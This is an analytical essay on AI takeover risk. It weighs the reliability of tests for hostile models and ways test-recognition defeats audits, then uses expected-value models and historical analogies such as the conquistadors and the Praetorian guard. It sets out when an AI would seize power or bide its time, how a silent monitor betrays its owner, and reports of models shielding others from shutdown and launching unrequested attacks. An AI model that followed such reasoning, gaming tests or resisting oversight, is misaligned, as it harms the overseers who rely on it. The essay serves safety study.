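Even a good test gives misleading results if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that 1% of models are hostile, and that a test raises an alarm for 90% of the hostile ones and 5% of the harmless ones. Among 10,000 models, the results would be:

| | Alarm | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

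Only 90 of the 585 alarms come from hostile models, so a model that sets off an alarm has about a 15% chance of being hostile. That is a good reason to investigate the model, but not enough to conclude that it is hostile. A model that passes has a 10 in 9,415 chance of being hostile, or about 0.1%, which is a tenth of the chance before the test. That may still be too high for a model with millions of copies. These rates are invented, and nobody knows what share of real models is hostile.

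Repeating the test reduces errors caused by chance variation in the model's answers, but not errors the test makes every time. If each result were independent, a second alarm would raise the probability of hostility from 15% to 77%, and a second pass would lower it from 0.1% to about 0.01%. But a test often misses a model for a reason that doesn't change, such as a cue that never appears in the prompts or a hostile plan unlike the probe's examples. If the test always misses the same 10 hostile models and always passes the same 9,405 harmless ones, a hundred passes are no stronger evidence that a model is harmless than one pass.

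A different test can help more. Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator identified one model's resistance to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model. It made ten guesses per run, so an auditor who didn't know the answer would have had 160 guesses and little to show which was right. The same investigator succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with sparse autoencoders and in 15 of 16 with the tool that wrote varied openings. Running copies of a model in different roles may also help, since a test can't reveal problems with a persona that never appears in it.

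A model that recognizes tests changes the numbers in the same way as a frightened crowd. Suppose a hostile model recognizes the test half the time and then always passes, and otherwise passes 10% of the time as before. It now passes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55% of the time, so the chance that a model that passes is hostile rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%. If a hostile model always recognizes the test, that chance is about 1%, the same as without testing. Repeating the test won't reveal the problem in that case, and the unbroken series of passes will look reassuring.

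These limits affect how much to hope for from interpretability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that looking inside models might let people find out what dangerous knowledge the models have and block all attempts to trick them. A related argument holds that a deceptive AI can easily say the right things but would find it much harder to fake its internal activity. Nanda writes in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that he no longer accepts this argument. Interpretability tools make errors too, and proving that a model contains no deception is much harder than finding some. Researchers who understood 99% of a model could still miss a deceptive mechanism in the rest. A commenter on his post thought researchers were nowhere near 99%, and that the best explanations so far accounted for perhaps 20% to 50% of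 the small parts they covered.

Nanda doesn't think tests of behaviour would be reliable enough for a superintelligent system either. He recommends combining several imperfect methods, because one may catch what another misses. By December 2025, his team had given up trying to understand models completely and was working on methods it could check on current ones, as he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The audits support his scepticism about high reliability but also suggest that imperfect methods are worth having, since a ruler who could detect even a third of disloyal generals would have been far safer than most.

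Imperfect monitoring can also deter. Suppose the ambitious AI from the earlier table, with a threshold of 0.27, has a plan that would succeed 60% of the time if nobody were watching. If monitors would stop half of such attempts, the chance of success falls to 30%, and the AI still goes ahead because it has little to lose if it fails. If they would stop two thirds, the chance falls to 20% and it stays loyal. This works only if the AI expects monitoring and can't tell when it is absent. A model that can distinguish a test from real use may also be able to tell when nobody is watching.

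## Small gaps in ability among humans, large gaps with AI

Monitors can lower an agent's chance of success, but that chance rises again if the agent becomes much more capable than the people guarding against it. History has no clear example of this, because no ruler has ever been much more capable than all his opponents combined.

Hobbes based his politics in *Leviathan* (1651) on the small gaps in ability among humans. He thought people were roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining others in the same danger. A man who has a 90% chance of beating any single opponent has only a 35% chance of beating ten in a row. To raise that to 99%, he would need a 99.9% chance of winning each fight, and people don't differ that much in ability.

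Hobbes thought equality led to conflict because when two people want the same thing, both have hope of getting it, so they fight. He listed three causes of quarrel: gain, safety and reputation. Only reputation needs anything like a status drive. He observed that a few people who enjoy conquest can force neighbours who would otherwise be content with what they have to expand in self-defence. His remedy was a common power strong enough to frighten everyone.

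His premise depends partly on the human body, since a strong man has to sleep and an assassin needs to reach him only once. Deleting one instance of a model leaves the weights intact, but today's models run in data centres that people can switch off.

In *Of Justice*, a section of his second *Enquiry* (1751), Hume considered what would happen without rough equality by imagining rational creatures so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He wrote that we ought to treat them gently out of humanity, but that rules of justice wouldn't strictly bind us. They would keep their possessions only with our permission, and our compassion would be their only protection. Hume added that Europeans, tempted by their great superiority to imagine themselves in this position towards American Indians, had abandoned justice and even humanity in their treatment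 of them.

Philosophers disagree about how far Hume based justice on power. Limongi, in *Asymmetries of power and frontiers of justice in Hume's philosophy*, argues that Hume thought rules of justice presuppose a certain equality of power. Hope (2010), in *The Circumstances of Justice*, denies that Hume reduced justice to mutual advantage. Hume's example matters more than this dispute for predicting conduct. When an agent is certain to succeed, only a preference for loyalty over winning restrains it, and in the Americas compassion was too weak a restraint.

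### What a few hundred soldiers could do

The widest gaps in power between human groups give some idea of what greater ability can achieve. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo used three conquests to argue that, to take over, an AI system wouldn't need godlike technology or more power than the rest of the world combined. He wrote it as a blog post and warned that he was not a historian.

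| | Hernán Cortés, Mexico | Francisco Pizarro, Peru | Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| European troops | About 500 in 1519, about 1,000 in 1521 | 168 in 1532 | Usually about 1,000 |
| Local help | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors | Some of the Inca generals | Rulers hostile to his enemies |
| Disease | Smallpox from 1520 | An epidemic before he arrived | No part |
| Opponents | An empire with resentful subjects | An empire ending a civil war | Separate states, some with more cannon |
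| Result | The capital fell in about two years | The capital fell in about a year, full control took 40 | Strategic ports |

Kokotajlo attributes the European conquests mostly to technology combined with strategic and diplomatic cunning. Cortés and Pizarro each captured an emperor and ruled through him for a time. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have taken Mexico, so he thinks equipment alone can't explain the result. He suggests the Europeans had more experience of this kind of conquest. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been taking ports around Africa for about a century.

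Historians have put more weight on the role of local people. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall stressed disease, steel weapons, and divisions among indigenous peoples, many of whom fought beside the Spaniards for their own reasons. He also argued that Cortés's methods, including seizing a local ruler, were standard practice among Spanish conquerors. This weakens the case that Cortés was a genius, but it supports Kokotajlo's point about experience.

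Readers of Kokotajlo's essay objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests. He replied that smallpox reached Mexico only after Cortés had entered the capital and held the emperor hostage, that it also killed Cortés's allies, and that Albuquerque succeeded without it. These are good answers for the fall of the Aztec capital, but weaker ones for Peru, where an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor and so started the civil war, and for the centuries of Spanish rule that followed. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that reading history books had not changed his overall opinion.

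His claim that the conquerors had few failures is less convincing. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four survived. In Chile the Mapuche, who had no emperor to capture and no capital to besiege, killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and kept most of their land until the nineteenth century. Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513. Among Europeans with similar weapons and experience, those who could seize a centre of power or recruit its enemies did best.

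Skill and equipment got small forces through their first encounters, when one defeat could have destroyed them. After that, most of their strength came from circumstances. By Kokotajlo's figures, Spaniards made up about 1% or less of the army that attacked the Aztec capital. Robert Clive's victory in Bengal in 1757 followed a similar pattern, without an epidemic. His force of about 3,000 defeated an army of perhaps 50,000 after one of the opposing commanders, Mir Jafar, had secretly agreed to hold back.

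Kokotajlo argues that if the conquerors had no advantage in cunning, his conclusion becomes even stronger, because even less ability was enough to conquer. This follows only if an AI system would find equally favourable circumstances, such as a civil war or an epidemic, which aren't part of its ability. But divided opponents are common, and Kokotajlo imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, until the advisers are the real rulers. An AI system could then get most of its strength from human supporters, as Cortés did.

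### What good behaviour shows when the odds are poor

A more capable system has a higher p, which changes how much we can learn from its good behaviour. The table includes the three agents from the first section and a fourth, an AI for which winning is worth 15 and loyalty is worth 20.

| Agent | Threshold | At p = 0.3 | At p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general who craves power and fears failure | 0.73 | Loyal | Seizes power |
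| The ambitious AI that loses little by failing | 0.27 | Seizes power | Seizes power |
| The AI that wants little from power | 0.75 | Loyal | Seizes power |
| The AI that prefers loyalty to winning | None | Loyal | Loyal |

At p = 0.3, three of the four agents behave identically, although two of them would seize power at better odds. Watching them for longer doesn't help if the odds stay the same. Suppose half of all models would never seize power, and the thresholds of the other half are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model that stays loyal when its chance is p would never seize power with probability

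0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − p)) = 1 / (2 − p).

This is 59% at p = 0.3 and 95% at p = 0.95. A thousand loyal choices at p = 0.3 still leave it at 59%, because they rule out only the models with thresholds below 0.3.

Even that conclusion is too generous if a model expects its chances to improve. At p = 0.3, the ambitious AI values an attempt at 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 10 = 23, slightly more than the 20 it gets from loyalty. If it expects p to reach 0.95 next year, an attempt then is worth 94.5, so it should wait. Suppose being retrained before then would be as bad for it as failing, at −10. Ignoring what it gains from loyal service in the meantime, it should still wait if it has at least a 32% chance of keeping its aims until next year.

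Developers often replace models within months, so a model has less reason to wait before trying to take power, unless it expects its successors to share its aims. Frequent replacement could therefore lead models to try early, when they would probably fail. These attempts would be dangerous, but they would also alert people to the risk while such attempts were still easy to stop.

Better evidence requires situations where a model believes it would succeed. Testers could keep the task and the prize the same while varying how likely the model is to get caught. If it never takes the prize when its chance of success is 30%, but takes it in 5% of runs when the chance is 70% and in 20% of runs when the chance is 95%, its restraint depends on the odds. If it refuses equally often at every level, that is some evidence that it has no threshold above which better odds change its behaviour, provided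 it believed the scenario. Suppressing the model's recognition of tests, as in the blackmail experiment, would help to check whether it did.

A model's reasons for refusing also matter. A model that refuses because it would get caught should become less safe as it gets better at hiding, whereas one that refuses because the act is wrong might not. Researchers could look for these reasons in the model's written reasoning and internal activity. They could also check what it does in real use when it has a nearly certain chance of a small gain, such as taking computing time that nobody tracks. A patient model might decline to protect its reputation, so passing would be weaker evidence than failing.

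We also learn the most from how people act when they have a good chance of seizing power. When George Washington resigned his commission to Congress in 1783, he commanded a victorious army that had serious grievances about its pay. Nobody knows whether he could have made himself ruler, but we learn more about him from his resignation than we would about a lieutenant who stayed loyal, because a lieutenant had no chance of taking power.

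### Reasons to doubt that ability brings control

A large gap in ability doesn't have to end in conquest. Powerful agents with conflicting aims often cooperate, or avoid or ignore each other. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves wander among them, and the wolves mostly leave the young monkeys alone and catch rodents. People could kill far more jellyfish than they do, but swimming elsewhere is easier. An AI system might likewise find new sources of energy more easily than it could take ours by force.

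These examples show that destruction is only one possible outcome. We can't use them to estimate how likely it is, because most pairs of species barely compete. People have also wiped out many rainforest species by clearing land, without wanting to harm them. Greater ability makes both peaceful and violent methods easier, so the result depends on which kind becomes easier faster and on what the agent wants.

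Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions the comparison of one AI with one human. She argues that humans became powerful mostly by sharing knowledge and working together, rather than through individual brilliance. An AI system would therefore face organizations equipped with computers, weapons and other AI systems. It might also be far better than people at some tasks but barely better at others. Her point about groups fits the conquest of Mexico, where most of the conquering army came from local cities, and Hobbes's point that a weak man can find allies.

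Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that existing work already addresses her objections or that a slightly different argument avoids them. One such argument drops the assumption of a single genius, since thousands of copies of a model can also share knowledge and divide up work. An AI's uneven abilities also protect people only if its plan needs something it is bad at and can't get from anyone else. Cortés, for example, had too few soldiers, but his allies supplied them.

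As Tarsney noted, one agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do many things, from power-over, the capacity to make others do things. Instrumental convergence is mainly about power-to, so an AI could have reason to seek power-to without any reason to rule people.

Bales then argues that an AI would want power over people only if it were strong enough to control them but still weak enough to need their labour or fear their resistance. He calls this range the "Goldilocks zone" and doubts that it must exist. Even an AI in this zone might do better by trading than by using force, because war is risky and people would fight back with AI systems of their own.

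If the gap in ability between AI and humans went beyond the range found among humans, people would resemble Hume's powerless creatures. An AI would have no reason to command us, but it could still take land, energy and materials that we need. Bales thinks an AI is most likely to do this if its goals cover vast scales and long periods and can never be fully satisfied. A system with modest goals would probably leave people enough. An AI could also control most of the galaxy's resources and leave Earth to us, a loss of influence that Bales still counts as a form of disempowerment.

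Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if one accepts Bostrom and Yudkowsky's assumptions about ability, goals and the pursuit of power, but that the arguments for those assumptions remain speculative. A measured gap in ability supports only the assumption about ability.

### Measured gaps and forecasts

AI systems already outperform skilled people at some of what Cortés did well. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. But persuading someone to donate is much easier than persuading an officer to risk prison and keep a secret for months.

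The gap is harder to measure in cyber operations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level, the top of its scale for cyber risk. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, a report by The Next Web (2026), describes tests by the AI Security Institute on an early version without OpenAI's cyber filters. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task, through software the targets relied on, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates depend on both ability and willingness, and they don't show how a real victim would respond. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, it locked them out within days.

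METR estimates that the task length at which an early Claude Mythos succeeds half the time is at least 16 hours, though it warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. This shows progress on long tasks, but a plan with ten such stages would succeed only about once in 1,000 tries if the stages were independent and none could be retried. Running copies of the model and allowing repeated attempts would improve those odds, while an alert opponent would worsen them.

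AI ability remains uneven. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Performance also depends on supporting software. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that on a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve, Astra scored 62.7% with standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context.

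Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete at roughly four months. At that rate, going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would take about seven doublings, or 28 months, which would be around the middle of 2028. The trend could slow, though, and software tasks with clear answers are only slightly like a struggle for control of a country.

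The measured gaps between AI and human ability are in particular conversations, some kinds of hacking, and software work that would take a person hours or days. The ability to run a hidden campaign for a year, supply it with hardware and defeat a state's response has been forecast but not measured. An AI system that tried to take over a country now would almost certainly fail, so the absence of attempts is little evidence of what AI systems would do if they were likely to succeed. They can already break into smaller targets, such as another company's servers, and they have both attacked such targets and refused to.

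## Which historical analogies carry over

Historical cases depend on different features, so a difference between people and AI systems can invalidate one analogy without affecting another. Five kinds of case come up often: the liberator who becomes a tyrant, the palace guard that chooses rulers, the regent for a child, the rising state, and the official who obeys because someone checks his work. Judging each analogy requires knowing what caused the historical outcome and whether the same cause is present in AI systems.

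### The liberator who becomes a tyrant

Robert Mugabe spent about ten years in prison under Rhodesia's white-minority government and then led a guerrilla movement against it. When the country became independent as Zimbabwe in April 1980, he became prime minister and promised reconciliation. From 1983 his army's Fifth Brigade killed thousands of civilians, perhaps as many as 20,000, in regions that supported his rival Joshua Nkomo. He stayed in power until the army forced him out in 2017.

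In *Kingdom, Power, Glory* (2017), the historian Stuart Doran used diplomatic and intelligence records to argue that Mugabe and his party had sought supremacy long before independence, which counts against the view that power corrupted a good man. Mugabe arranged for North Korea to train the brigade in October 1980, six months after he had promised reconciliation. He also inherited a state of emergency from the government he had fought, which allowed detention without trial, and he kept it in force until 1990.

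If Doran is right, someone who had long wanted supremacy gained an office with few checks. People who cite such cases usually want to show that a well-meaning AI system would also become a tyrant once it had power. That would require the system to come to enjoy ruling, or to have wanted supremacy all along, and an AI system need not do either. The analogy therefore makes AI look more dangerous than the case justifies. But the emergency powers would be just as dangerous if held by a system with mistaken aims and no love of power.

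### The palace guard

The Praetorian Guard protected the Roman emperors and was the main armed force in the capital. Cassius Dio's *Roman History* (1927 translation) describes what the guard did in AD 193, when Dio was a senator in Rome. Pertinax had just become emperor after the murder of Commodus. He found only a million sesterces in the treasury, but sold Commodus's possessions and paid each guardsman the 12,000 he had promised. He also stopped the looting that Commodus had allowed, and the guards hated him for it.

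After Pertinax had reigned for 87 days, 200 of the Praetorian guards marched into the palace with drawn swords. No other soldiers barred the way, and the palace staff opened the doors. Pertinax went out to talk to the guards. They looked at the ground and put away their swords, but then one man stepped forward and struck him, and the rest joined in.

The guards then sold the empire to the higher of two bidders. Pertinax's father-in-law, Sulpicianus, bid from inside the camp, and a rich senator, Didius Julianus, bid from outside. Julianus won by raising the bid from 20,000 to 25,000 sesterces per soldier. In Herodian's history (1961 translation), the guards advertise the sale from their walls and refuse to deal with Sulpicianus because they fear he might avenge Pertinax. Dio also mentions this fear, so the guards weren't thinking only about money. But both writers had a point to make about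 Rome's decline. A review in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2017) notes that the historian Guy de la Bédoyère finds their picture of a guard neglecting its duty stereotyped. He thinks the guard was most dangerous when power was vacant or the leadership was weak.

Herodian blames the sale, and later revolts, on the failure to punish the murderers. About two months later, Septimius Severus arrived with an army from the Danube and punished the guards. He invited them to parade unarmed. According to Herodian, his troops surrounded them, stripped them and drove them out of Rome, while Dio writes that he executed the killers of Pertinax. Severus then filled the guard with his own soldiers, but in 238 guardsmen murdered two joint emperors. Since guardsmen still killed emperors after the original men had been replaced, their position probably explains the murders more than their characters do.

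A company that lets one AI system run its security, or check all its other systems, puts that system in a position similar to the guards'. Any aim that the owner was obstructing could replace looting as the motive, so the system wouldn't need to be greedy. It could also betray the owner without attacking anyone. In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Jack Paine points out that an army can betray a ruler by failing to defend him, as the guards and porters who stood aside did. A monitor that raised no alarm would do the same. If all 200 guards were copies of one model, they might not hesitate as the human guards did.

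McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that a strong outside threat makes soldiers more loyal, because soldiers who overthrow a government must then face its enemies themselves. This is a reason for hope. Suppose a guard has a 90% chance of removing its ruler but only a 25% chance of surviving the enemy attack that follows. Its overall chance of success is about 22%, which is too low even for the ambitious AI with a threshold of 0.27.

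Outside enemies give an AI guard less reason to stay loyal than they gave a human one. A guardsman expected to lose his post or his life if the enemy won, but an enemy that captured a useful model might keep running it. So the analogy carries over, but anyone who relies on outside enemies to keep an AI guard loyal will overestimate how safe the guard is.

### The regent for a child

Wang Mang became regent of China in 1 BC for a boy of about eight. When the boy died in AD 6, Wang Mang passed over older candidates and chose an heir who was about a year old. Three years later he took the throne himself, and rebels killed him in AD 23. The main account comes from Ban Gu, who wrote under the dynasty that Wang Mang had interrupted and portrayed him as having been a hypocrite from the start. The modern historian Hans Bielenstein was much more sceptical of this charge. Wang Mang's motives are a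 poor basis for any analogy because they are disputed.

His opportunity is much clearer. The emperor couldn't judge his decisions, many officials owed him their careers, and he chose the emperor's successor himself. His aunt, the dowager empress, kept the imperial seal and is said to have thrown it down in anger when he demanded it, but by then she couldn't stop him.

Peter, Duke of Coimbra, began governing Portugal for his young nephew Afonso V in 1439 and gave up the government in 1448, when the king was sixteen. His enemies at court soon persuaded Afonso that he was a traitor, and he died fighting the royal army in 1449. In the seizure condition, a regent's C includes what will happen to him after he hands over power. A young king can't reliably promise to protect a former regent from his enemies, so even a loyal regent has a reason to hesitate. A developer who asks an AI system to give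 up some control, and may then retrain it, has the same difficulty making a believable promise.

The regency is a poor guide in other ways. A regent's chance of usurping the throne usually falls every year, because he has to act before the child grows up. If AI systems keep improving, their chance rises, and the people they serve never come of age. A child king was also protected by adults about as able as the regent, such as the nobles who opposed Peter. An AI system might be abler than everyone who could object, except perhaps other AI systems.

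The regent analogy carries over only in part. Examples of loyal regents make AI look safer than it is, because those regents handed power to someone who had become able to use it, and other adults were watching them.

### The rising state

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have shared. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer some agreement to war, but one of them will later have a reason to break it and nobody can force it to comply.

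Suppose two states divide something worth 1 a year. Each values next year's share at 90% of this year's, so having all of it forever is worth 10. If they fight, the winner keeps everything and each side loses 2. The rising state would win with probability 0.3 now and 0.7 from next year on.

If they fight now, the declining state can expect 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 and the rising state 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1. Both would prefer a permanent division that gave the declining state 55%, since it would be worth 5.5 to the declining state and 4.5 to the rising state. But next year fighting will be worth only 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 to the declining state, so the rising state can then demand 90% and leave it 10%, which is also worth 1. Even if the declining state gets the whole amount this year, peace brings it only 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, less than the 5 it can expect from attacking now.

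More generally, the declining state attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c is what war costs the declining state, and δ is the value of next year's share relative to this year's. In the example the left side is 0.33 and the right side is 0.02. If the rising state's chance grew only from 0.30 to 0.35, the left side would be 0.015 and the declining state could accept peace.

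Fearon stresses that the declining state in this model attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, whether or not it fears an attack. Neither state is greedy or mistaken about the other's intentions. His main example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but everyone could see that it would have little reason to keep such a promise once it was stronger.

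Fearon doesn't think this logic caused the war by itself, since German leaders hoped Russia would back down. Mombauer, in *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, uses newly available documents to support the view that German leaders knowingly risked war to improve their country's worsening position. Marc Trachtenberg, in a paper discussed by H-Diplo/ISSF, finds similar thinking among Russian and French leaders, as one would expect if the situation mattered more than German character.

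Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the model to AI systems that have roughly human levels of power and aims that conflict with ours. He expects the AI systems' chance of winning to rise as developers use more data and computing power, and perhaps to jump if the systems improve themselves. People might then attack early, or the AI systems might strike first. Goldstein adds that some compromises would also shift power. An AI system that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later dispute. Finland had a similar fear in 1939, that if it gave Stalin a few islands, he would use them to demand more.

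States can't easily stop a rival's population or industry from growing, but people decide whether to train a more capable model. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* discusses a related objection to Fearon by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro. They argue that if a state has to choose to become stronger, for example by building a nuclear weapon, and its rival can see it doing so, the threat of attack should deter it. War then requires uncertainty, as in 2003, when the US government believed that Iraq had a weapons programme. By the same reasoning, visible steps in AI training are less dangerous than hidden ones, because people can stop before a step they fear.

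Fearon also assumes that each side's aims stay the same. Germany couldn't retrain the Russian government, but developers can retrain a model, and a model's successor may not share its aims. A model therefore has less reason to want its successor to be powerful, but its promises may not bind that successor. If AI systems became vastly more powerful than people, bargaining theory would stop being useful. Goldstein compares that situation to humans stepping on anthills.

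The commitment problem carries over to two governments racing to build much better AI, because neither can stop or change the other. It carries over less well to today's AI systems. Their owners can still stop or change them, so treating them as already rising states makes them look more dangerous than they are.

### The official who obeys under audit

In *The Sinews of Power* (1989), the historian John Brewer described how eighteenth-century Britain collected its excise, a tax on goods such as beer. An officer measured the beer in each brewer's vats and recorded the result. A supervisor later turned up without warning, measured again and compared the figures. The excise board also moved officers between districts to keep them from becoming too friendly with local brewers. In 1765 it dismissed Thomas Paine, later famous for his pamphlets on American independence, for recording inspections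 he hadn't made.

Most officers presumably wanted to keep their salaries. A model doesn't need a salary, but a developer who finds a fault in the model can retrain it. A test that looks like ordinary work can replace the supervisor's surprise visit, unless the model recognizes the test.

Two other parts of the system, rechecking and rotation, are harder to reproduce with AI. Any supervisor could measure a vat as well as the officer, but people may be unable to check an AI system's security design or research plan. Rotation worked because the new officer had his own character and no friends in the district. Replacing one AI instance with another removes any arrangement stored in the first one's context, but the new instance has the same weights and may make the same arrangement again. A checker built on the same weights may also overlook the same faults.

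The excise analogy therefore carries over to work that a person or an independent system can measure again. For other work, it makes AI look safer than it is, because an unbroken record of passed audits may only mean that nobody could recognize a failure.

### The verdicts compared

The cells under the six features show whether the conditions each historical outcome depended on also hold for AI systems. In the first four cases, the outcome depended on others having no effective way to act against the agent. In the first three, it also depended on others failing to see or judge in time what the agent would do.

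| Case | Motive | Helpers | Levers | Inspection | Ability gap | Continuity of self | Verdict | Likely error makes AI look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberator | Only if imitated | Yes | Not yet | Partly | Not needed | Partly | Misleads | More dangerous |
| Palace guard | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Not needed | Not needed | Carries over | Safer |
| Regent | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, and it may grow | Partly | In part | Safer |
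| Rising state | Partly | Not needed | Not yet | Not needed | Yes, if AI keeps improving | Partly | In part | More dangerous |
| Audited official | No, but retraining can replace it | Partly | Yes, through retraining | Partly | Only if people can check the work | Not needed | In part | Safer |

The palace guard analogy carries over best, partly because it depends on the fewest conditions. Two hundred men with access to the palace had to act together for an afternoon, and they didn't need unusual ability or a plan that lasted for years. Usurpers like Wang Mang needed more conditions to hold for longer, so there are more points where a difference between people and AI systems could weaken the analogy.

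The two "not yet" verdicts apply to systems whose owners can still switch them off or retrain them. They would change if a system escaped its owner's control or a government came to depend on it too heavily to stop it.

### Do structural analogies always transfer?

The rule that structural analogies transfer to AI and psychological ones don't is right in only some cases. It works for the Praetorians and, if one explains him by a love of power, for Mugabe. But the analogies with the regent, the rising state and the audited official are all mainly structural, and they carry over only in part.

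These three analogies fail where the original case depended on an unstated human limit. Historians of regencies assume that children grow up and that no courtier is a hundred times abler than the others. Fearon could assume that a state's aims don't change when it becomes stronger, because no outsider can rewrite them. The excise board could assume that a new officer was a different person from the previous one. Historians had no reason to list such facts as causes, because the facts were the same in every case they studied.

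The rule also fails in the other direction, because a model can acquire human psychology by imitation, which may be why some models protected others from shutdown. A model put in charge of a revolution might draw on everything it had read about liberators, including those who became tyrants. Imitation could also bring restraint. Shame made the Praetorians lower their swords in front of Pertinax in AD 193, and a model that imitated this human emotion might also hold back, although the Praetorians' shame lasted only until one of them struck him.

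Traits that a model learns by imitating humans are less dependable than the same traits in humans, though. Mugabe kept his aims through ten years in prison, while a model's ambition may disappear when the prompt changes. So even if most humans have a trait, an argument that relies on it needs evidence that the particular model shows it under the conditions in which people will use the model.

A better test than the rule is to replace the human in the historical case with an agent that doesn't age, can work as many copies, and has aims that someone else can edit. The analogy is strong if the outcome still follows, as it does for the palace guard. Otherwise, the step where the outcome changes is the one to investigate.

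### How two careful readers could disagree

The analogy to a rising state is the hardest of the five to judge, because careful people could agree on nearly everything about it and still disagree about whether it carries over to AI. Goldstein lists AI systems being "famously uninterpretable" among his reasons to expect conflict, but Davidson expects AI systems to be easier to monitor than people. Davidson grants that superhuman systems may be hard to monitor, but suggests that bootstrapping might work, which could mean using each generation of trusted systems to help check the next.

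These claims conflict less than they seem to. Goldstein asks whether people could predict how an AI system would pursue its goals and who would win a war. Davidson compares AI training with evolution and with human upbringing. People could understand a model better than they understand a general, and still not well enough to predict who would win a war.

Even a perfect reading of an AI system's motives wouldn't show whether its restraint will last once it could gain by breaking an agreement. In Fearon's model, both sides already know each other's motives and still fight. Training might produce restraint that lasts, and states have nothing comparable to training.

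In the earlier example, let people be the declining side, and let r be the probability that the AI system keeps to the 55% agreement after it becomes stronger. If it does, people get 5.5. If it breaks the agreement next year, they get 0.55 this year and 0.9 from then on, or 1.45 in total. Stopping the system now, at the cost of a conflict and of losing its work, is worth 5. People should then accept the agreement only if

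5.5r + 1.45(1 − r) > 5,

which requires r to be above about 88%.

A reader who sides with Davidson might put r at 95%, which makes the agreement worth about 5.3, so she would let development continue and say that the 1914 analogy is misleading. A reader closer to Goldstein might put r at 70%, which makes the agreement worth about 4.3, so he would stop development and say that the analogy holds. The two readers agree about Germany, Fearon's model and how fast AI is improving. They differ only on whether restraint that developers train into a system and check while it is weak will last once the system or its successor becomes strong.

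Researchers could begin to measure this by training restraint into a model, making the model more capable with further training that never mentions restraint, and then offering it a nearly certain gain for breaking its word. They would need to repeat this over several generations, since small losses add up. If restraint has an independent 98% chance of surviving each generation, and nobody notices and repairs a failure, it has about an 89% chance of surviving six generations and about an 87% chance of surviving seven. On those numbers, the first reader would be right to continue for six generations but not a seventh.
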